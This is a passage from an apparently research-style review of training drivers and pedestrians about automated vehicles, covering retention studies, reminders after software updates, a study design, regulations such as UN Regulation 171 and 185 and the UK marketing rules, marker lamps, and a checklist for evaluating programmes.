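One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that owners often see a car ahead move off-centre in its lane but seldom come up behind a slow motorcycle on a highway. The exact p-values are also somewhat uncertain, because the published statistics imply 117 people in this comparison, but only 105 had driven.

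Carney and colleagues conclude that six months of experience did not bring owners up to the level of people who had received a short but thorough introduction. This is a strong argument for training, although the comparison favours the people who received the introduction. Gaspar and colleagues had chosen this strong group partly for what its members already knew, and nearly half of them had used adaptive cruise control before. The group scored 92% on limits, but this was right after the training. Nobody retested its members six months later, when their score might have fallen towards the owners' 66%. The owners did not drive the simulator at the start, so it is also unclear whether six months of ownership changed their driving.

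### Retesting people after a lesson

Very few experiments teach people about automated vehicles and test them again after a delay. The clearest examples for drivers are Boelhouwer and colleagues' study of an in-car tutor and Feinauer and colleagues' study of an online lesson. Both retested participants after only two weeks, and neither had an untrained group. There appears to be no comparable study of pedestrians. Joisten and colleagues brought participants back within five days, but trained them again on the eHMI at the start of every session.

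After the online lesson, knowledge declined over the two weeks, and feedback may have slowed the decline. Boelhouwer and colleagues tested decisions instead of knowledge because, in their earlier work, good test scores had not predicted how people used the automation. Two weeks later, they repeated the eight scenes that had followed the ten-minute break, with different scenery. The automation could not handle half of these scenes. The percentages below are approximate.

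| Error | Brochure, same day | Tutor, same day | Brochure, two weeks later | Tutor, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the automation on when it couldn't cope | 21% | 16% | 14% | 5% |
| Took over when it could cope | 21% | 18% | 16% | 34% |

Neither group became more likely to make the dangerous error, which is encouraging. But leaving the automation on in those scenes usually ended in a crash, so the first day had already given drivers a memorable lesson in each one. Only 22 of the 38 drivers came back, so the two days' results don't come from the same set of people.

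The second row suggests that the lasting effect of tutoring was partly caution. Five of the 11 tutored drivers took over on a highway with gentle bends and a few other cars, which the car could easily handle, compared with one of the 11 who had read the brochure. In a retention test that included only scenes the car couldn't handle, this caution would have looked like knowledge.

Research on ordinary driving has tested knowledge after much longer delays. *Predictors of long-term knowledge retention in the driver theory test* reports on 50,857 people who answered 20 new theory questions years after qualifying. Their knowledge had improved on some questions and declined on others. The researchers suggest that people remember what they use in everyday driving and forget isolated rules, which is consistent with drivers forgetting the limits of an automated system when they never encounter them.

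Whether the effects last needs to be studied separately in older drivers. In *Older Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairments Show Less Driving Errors*, Teasdale, Simoneau and colleagues (2016) found that several simulator sessions reduced driving errors among older people with mild cognitive impairment, but that the improvement did not last. People with a cognitive impairment are a special case, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the benefits Zhou and colleagues measured in drivers in their seventies would last for months.

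Drivers may also stop watching the road even though they remember that they should. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* found that after six weeks of getting used to a Level 2 system, drivers paid significantly less attention to driving on undemanding roads. A questionnaire testing what they remember could easily miss this.

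### Refreshers

Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of a system's limits from time to time, and suggest using the displays that most cars already have. The recommendation follows from their results, but they did not test it, and there seems to be no published trial of how often drivers need reminding or what a reminder should contain. The evidence on ordinary driver training is little better. *Are interventions effective at improving driving in older drivers?*, a review, notes that few studies have measured long-term retention and that researchers still need to find out when to offer a refresher.

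Until someone runs such a trial, the best guide to choosing reminders is what drivers tend to forget. A reminder that the car keeps its distance would annoy drivers needlessly, because they see it do so on every trip. A reminder is more useful for a limit that the driver hasn't met for months but might meet soon, such as snow-covered lane markings in late autumn. If drivers doubt a limit because nothing has ever gone wrong, a ten-second video will probably persuade them better than a line of text.

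Reminders could also make drivers too cautious, as Boelhouwer and colleagues' tutor may have done. A refresher should therefore include a scene the car can handle, and a trial should count unnecessary takeovers as well as late ones.

### When an update makes old knowledge wrong

An update can make a driver's correct belief about a car false. If an update enables the car to detect stationary vehicles, a driver who remembers being taught that it can't will take over needlessly. When an update removes an ability, remembering the old lesson is dangerous because the driver may not take over when needed.

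Some drivers test software updates themselves. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version that drivers had to supervise, described switching it on after each release to find out what it could do. One tried every update "on the same sections of road". If it repeatedly did something very bad on one section, that driver stopped using it there until the next update. This is a reasonable way to learn how the system handles a familiar junction, but it can't reveal a change that matters only in fog or at night, and it involves other road users who haven't agreed to take part.

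Kim (2024), in *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, studied how drivers adapt when software changes their car remotely. Features that stayed the same helped them understand the new system, while inconsistencies between old and new made it harder. Drivers who had tried a new system that helped control the car understood it better but were not necessarily more confident. Those who had tried one that warned of collisions or intervened to prevent them were more confident but understood it no better. They resemble the owners in Carney and colleagues' study who were confident but had a weak understanding. Drivers probably learn little from using a collision system because it does nothing on most drives.

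According to St. Louis American's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, which describes University of Iowa research on over-the-air updates, drivers don't necessarily need to be taught about changes to systems that require nothing from them, such as automatic emergency braking. This makes sense as long as drivers don't rely on such systems. But some drivers confuse emergency braking with cruise control, and a change in when the car brakes by itself would matter for them.

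A notice after an update should tell the driver what the car did before, what it does now, and what the driver must do differently. "Improved performance in curves" does none of this. For a Level 3 car whose limit has changed, a more useful notice might be: "Until now, the car asked you to take over in curves with a radius under 230 m. It can now drive in curves down to 180 m. It will still ask you to take over in sharper ones."

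Software updates also complicate research because the correct answers may change halfway through a six-month study, and an old answer key would then mark outdated answers as correct. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) recommends that long-term evaluations deliberately include changes in what the car can do, check whether drivers recognise the changed limits, and record software versions. When drivers are asked about a changed limit, scoring would be more informative if researchers recorded whether they gave the new rule, the old rule, or neither. A driver who gives the old rule has remembered the lesson but missed the update, and needs different help from one who remembers neither rule.

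### A design for measuring retention

To test whether a lesson's effects last, researchers need an untrained comparison group, because untrained drivers also learn by driving. The following design would suit a lesson for people buying their first car with driver assistance.

1. Randomly assign buyers to the lesson or to a neutral talk of the same length. To test refreshers as well, add a third group that gets the lesson and a reminder after three months.
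2. Write three sets of questions that cover the same functions and limits with different statements and scenes. Pilot them to check that they are equally hard, and rotate them so that each set appears equally often at each test.
3. Test everyone just before the lesson or talk and just after it. Then test each person only once more, half of each group after one month and half after six. Every test is also a reminder, so people who took both later tests would no longer show what happens without one.
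4. Record how far each person drives with the system on, which limits they meet, and which software version the car is running.
5. At the delayed visit, start with a simulator drive that people believe is about something else, such as comfort. Include one unannounced edge case and one similar scene that the system can handle. At Level 2, the system should fail silently. At Level 3, it should issue a request to intervene for a limit that the driver hasn't met since the lesson.
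6. Ask the questions after the drive, because asking them before would give the edge case away. Leave the limit that caused the edge case out of the score, since the driver has just seen the answer.

The share of the training gain that remains after a delay is:

R = (T₁ − U₁) / (T₀ − U₀)

T is the trained group's average score and U is the untrained group's. The subscript 0 marks the test right after the lesson, and 1 marks the delayed test. If the groups had different average scores before the lesson, T and U are instead each group's change from that earlier score.

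The numbers in this example are invented. Both groups score 50% before the lesson. Half the questions cover limits that most people met during the six months, and the other half cover limits that most people didn't meet.

| | Trained, after lesson | Untrained, after talk | Trained, six months | Untrained, six months | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits met | 80% | 52% | 84% | 70% | 50% |
| Limits not met | 80% | 52% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
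| All limits | 80% | 52% | 74% | 60% | 50% |

Compared with the untrained group, the trained group kept 14 of its original 28-point advantage after six months, or 50%. The trained group was still 24 points above its starting score, but the untrained group had improved by 10 points without the lesson. With no untrained group for comparison, researchers might report that 80% of the gain had lasted, because the trained group kept 24 of the 30 points it first gained.

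R is the same in every row, but for opposite reasons. On the limits that people met, trained drivers forgot nothing and untrained drivers caught up, so the lesson protected people in the meantime. On the limits they didn't meet, trained drivers lost 16 points and need a refresher. Researchers should therefore always publish the four averages beside R. They should also give a confidence interval, and not calculate R if the lesson made little difference to begin with, because dividing by a small and uncertain number can produce almost any result.

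Lasting effects also take more people to detect. If a lesson raises scores by 0.8 standard deviations, a study needs about 25 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect immediately afterward. If half of that effect remains at the delayed test, the study needs about 98 per group. Boelhouwer and colleagues lost 42% of their drivers in two weeks. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 170 people per group for each delay. Paying people mainly for the last visit would help reduce dropout.

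The design is simpler with pedestrians, because few of them will encounter the vehicle between tests. Researchers could teach one group the meaning and limits of a display, give another a neutral talk, and test both again in virtual reality a month later without mentioning the display. The first crossings would show whether people still understand the signal. After several cars have signaled and stopped, one should signal and drive on, to test whether people who remember what the signal means also remember to watch the car.

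## Who gives the instruction in practice, and what the rules require

In an experiment, researchers choose what to teach and can check whether people learned it. Outside the laboratory, manufacturers do much of the teaching, and vehicle regulations set the minimum they must tell drivers. At the end of 2026, these rules mostly require manufacturers to provide information. Only the Chinese standard expressly requires training, and no rule clearly requires proof that drivers have understood.

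### What manufacturers must tell drivers

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver supervises. Its original text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to provide free information beyond the user manual, such as documents, videos or a website, in terms that a non-technical audience can understand. The information must cover:

- the driver's responsibilities
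- what the system can and can't do
- what its messages mean and how to override it
- how the car behaves when it reaches or exceeds the system's boundaries

Manufacturers also must not mislead customers about the system's capabilities or its level of automation.

The list includes functions, limits, signals and duties, but not the reasons for the limits. Knowing those reasons would help drivers predict failures that the information doesn't mention.

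A second gap is in how manufacturers present the system's limits. They must tell the approval authority which boundaries the system cannot detect and justify why this is safe, but they don't have to point these out separately to drivers. These are the limits drivers most need to know, because the car can't warn them when it reaches one.

The regulation also covers teaching during the drive, requiring in-car messages to "actively encourage driver understanding" of the system's state, its capabilities and the driver's tasks. But the general specifications don't require training or a test. Before the system can start assisting, the driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must be able to monitor the driver and have detected no relevant fault. None of the listed conditions concerns what the driver knows. Manufacturers may add conditions, so they could apparently lock the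 system until the driver passes a quiz.

Monitoring drivers makes up for some of what they don't know. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt drivers to look at the road once they have looked away for five seconds. This helps a driver who wrongly believes that watching is unnecessary, but not one who is watching and expects the car to brake for a stationary vehicle that it can't detect.

The United Nations (2025) has since notified countries of amendments. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the road safety group ETSC objects that newer rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, which it believes blurs the line between assistance and automation. If drivers may let go of the wheel, lessons have to make it especially clear that they must still watch the road.

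A UN forum adopted the first global rules for Level 3 and above in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of these is UN Regulation No. 185. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, describes a requirement for clear guidance on how the system works, its limitations and safety precautions. It is unclear whether the regulation also requires training or a test.

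Regulation No. 185 was not yet binding in early December. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and allowed six months for objections, so the objection period runs until at least late January 2027. The regulation is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. The United States, China and Canada belong to a separate agreement, whose parallel rules Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a non-binding template.

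In papers summarised by the regulatory archive GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC propose changing the rules so that drivers must show an appropriate response before the system hands over control. If the car cancels a handover, it would have to give the driver the reason. The first proposal would provide a useful check of what the driver does at the handover, but not of whether the driver knows the system's limits.

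China has gone further on training. On 2 July 2026, its industry ministry announced a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, according to MarkLines' *China officially releases mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). It applies from 1 January 2027. Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems*, drawing on the ministry's account, reports that the requirements include user instructions and training. It is unclear what the training must contain or whether drivers will have to pass a test. Practice with feedback and a video that drivers can skip could both count as training, but they would probably have very different effects.

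### What sellers may not call a car

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also tries to prevent false beliefs through its marketing rules, which require no information, training or proof of understanding. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* consultation form describes the two offences these rules create. The first is using a protected term to promote or supply a vehicle that the government has not authorised or listed as self-driving. The second is issuing a commercial communication that is likely to make people think such a vehicle can drive itself without a human monitoring or controlling it.

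The second offence matters because a seller can mislead people without using a protected term. For example, an advert might do so by showing the driver of a Level 2 car reading a book.

The UK government (2026) has now made the regulations that protect the terms. The protected terms include "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and "automated driving", according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* (2026). The regulations start on 7 January 2027, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

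Removing a misleading word doesn't teach anyone where a system fails, and the rule can't change the beliefs of people who have already bought a car. Researchers could measure the rule's effect by asking car buyers, before and after it starts in January, whether particular Level 2 models need constant supervision. They could ask the same questions in a country whose rules have not changed.

### Before the function is switched on

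Manufacturers can explain a function through a dealer, a video or an in-car tutorial, and can require a quiz before the function will work. Dealers can answer questions, but used-car buyers and other members of the household may never meet one. A video gives everybody the same explanation and is easy to replay. An in-car tutorial can reach whoever is driving, if the car recognises that the driver is new.

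A compulsory quiz is the only one of these that checks understanding, and how well it does so depends on its design. If a quiz has five true/false questions and a pass mark of four, someone who guesses has a 19% chance of passing on one attempt and 46% over three attempts with new questions each time. With four options per question, those chances fall to under 2% and about 5%. If the car repeats the same questions after showing the answers, almost anyone can pass on the second attempt without understanding the system.

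The questions should mostly describe scenes that the car can and can't handle. A driver who gets one wrong should see why, then get a different scene that involves the same limit. The car should show the questions again when another person drives it or an update changes a limit, because a pass shows only what one driver knew at the time.

### People who never chose the technology

These duties mostly leave out pedestrians and cyclists. The information under Regulation No. 171 is for drivers, FIA describes the guidance under No. 185 as help for users, and the British offences concern what sellers tell customers. FIA plans for its member clubs to teach drivers their new obligations and the limits of automation. Many drivers also walk, but the clubs would need a different lesson for crossing the road, and other ways to reach children and adults who don't drive.

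Liu and Hirayama propose teaching people through television commercials, which could reach those who would never attend a lesson. But viewers can't ask questions and nobody checks that they have understood, so a commercial is a much weaker form of instruction than the one in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), the preliminary account of their car park experiment.

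A commercial also has to suit every automated vehicle its viewers might meet. A 30-second version could be:

"Some cars now drive themselves. When one comes towards you, watch what it does. A light or a message can be wrong, or meant for somebody else. Wait until the car has stopped. Then check the other lanes, because the next driver may not stop. If the car starts to move, get out of its way."

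This takes under 25 seconds to read aloud and doesn't depend on any particular display. A robotaxi operator could add an explanation of its own signals on posters where its cars run, and a school could add practice at a pretend crossing.

Even a good commercial would have a small average effect, because many people would miss it. If half of a region's residents saw it and their correct answers rose from 50% to 60%, the regional average would rise to only 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, researchers would have to survey about 1,560 people where the commercial ran and as many elsewhere. They should include several regions with the commercial and several without it, because a local crash or the arrival of robotaxis could also change people's answers.

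### Many displays and one proposed lamp

General instruction can't explain every display because designs differ so much. Colley and colleagues cite studies of light bands, signals that change with distance, and a car with gazing eyes. If people need nine encounters to learn one design, they may need 27 to learn three unrelated ones.

Regulators are closer to agreeing on a simpler signal, the marker lamp, which shows that an automated driving system is in control. It doesn't show whether the car has detected anyone or is about to stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR* (2025) reports that experts at a UN meeting in October 2025 backed lamps that all road users, including pedestrians, could see from any direction. Japan wanted the lamp rules ready by mid-2026, along with the rules for automated driving.

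They were not ready, and drafts have differed on whether the lamps should be compulsory. A June 2026 draft in the GlobalAutoRegs archive required blue-green lamps at the front and rear that came on automatically and could not be switched by hand. By September, a working draft covered lamps only if a manufacturer fitted them, and tentatively allowed countries to prohibit them (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS marker lamps*, 2026). Japan again proposed mandatory front and rear lamps in October. In mid-November, GlobalAutoRegs was still listing comments on the draft.

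On 23 October 2026, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed allowing cars to have four to eight steady cyan lights that could show when nobody in the car is expected to watch the road, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). A driverless car without the lights would still be legal, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*.

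If the lamps are optional, people can learn that a lit lamp means the car is driving itself, but they can't assume that an unlit car has a human driver, because it may be an automated car without lamps. Even mandatory lamps would sometimes be off under Japan's proposal, because each would turn off while the direction indicator on its side was working.

The marker lamp's colour could also confuse pedestrians. Lee and colleagues tested a cyan light band in Leeds that meant the car was giving way, but a marker lamp of nearly the same colour would also be lit on a car that isn't stopping. Japan's proposal rules out flashing lamps, which would help pedestrians tell the marker lamp from a pulsing band, but only if they knew the difference. Before the rules become final, researchers should show people cars with lit lamps, some stopping and some not, and ask what the light means.

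Japan supports its proposal with a survey in which about 70% of respondents in four countries wanted cars to show on the outside whether they were in automated mode. The survey is not evidence that people would understand the lamp.

### Which channels have evidence behind them

The table shows how far researchers have measured each channel's effect on accuracy.

| Channel | Evidence of an effect on accuracy |
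|---|---|
| Manual | Measured, mostly soon after reading. It helped with some tasks and not others. |
| Video | Measured. Viewers in Ebnali and colleagues' study scored higher on a knowledge test than untrained drivers. |
| Dealer briefing | Indirect. Short explanations helped Zhou and colleagues' drivers, but researchers gave them, not dealers. |
| In-car teaching | Measured. Explanations raised test scores in Matsuo and colleagues' study, but Boelhouwer and colleagues' tutor had no clear advantage once it stopped prompting. |
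| Compulsory quiz | Partial. Questions with feedback raised scores in Feinauer and colleagues' online study, but passing did not unlock a function. |
| Limits on marketing terms | None yet for the British rules, which start in January 2027. |
| Television commercial | Apparently none. The nearest test is the three-minute video about a directional light, which measured crossing times and ratings. |
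| School lesson or public course | Apparently none for lessons on automated vehicles. |
| Marker lamp | None in the survey behind Japan's proposal. |

### A checklist for judging a programme

1. **Content.** Does it cover functions, limits, signals, reasons and the person's own duties? Does it identify the limits that the car can't detect?
2. **Version.** Does it name the vehicle and software it applies to, and is somebody responsible for correcting it after an update?
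3. **Reach.** Who misses it? Check used-car buyers, second drivers, children, cyclists and people who can't read the language.
4. **Advertising.** Do the company's adverts and product names agree with the lesson?
5. **Accuracy.** Do people answer questions with known right answers, including scenes that the car can handle? Do the results show limits separately, beside the score expected from guessing?
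6. **Comparison.** Did a similar group go without the programme and take the same test?
7. **Behaviour.** Has anyone observed what drivers do when the system reaches a limit, or what pedestrians do when a car signals and doesn't stop?
8. **Delay.** Did the organisers test people again months later, without a reminder first?
9. **Consequences.** Do the organisers publish the results, and have they decided which result would make them change the lesson?
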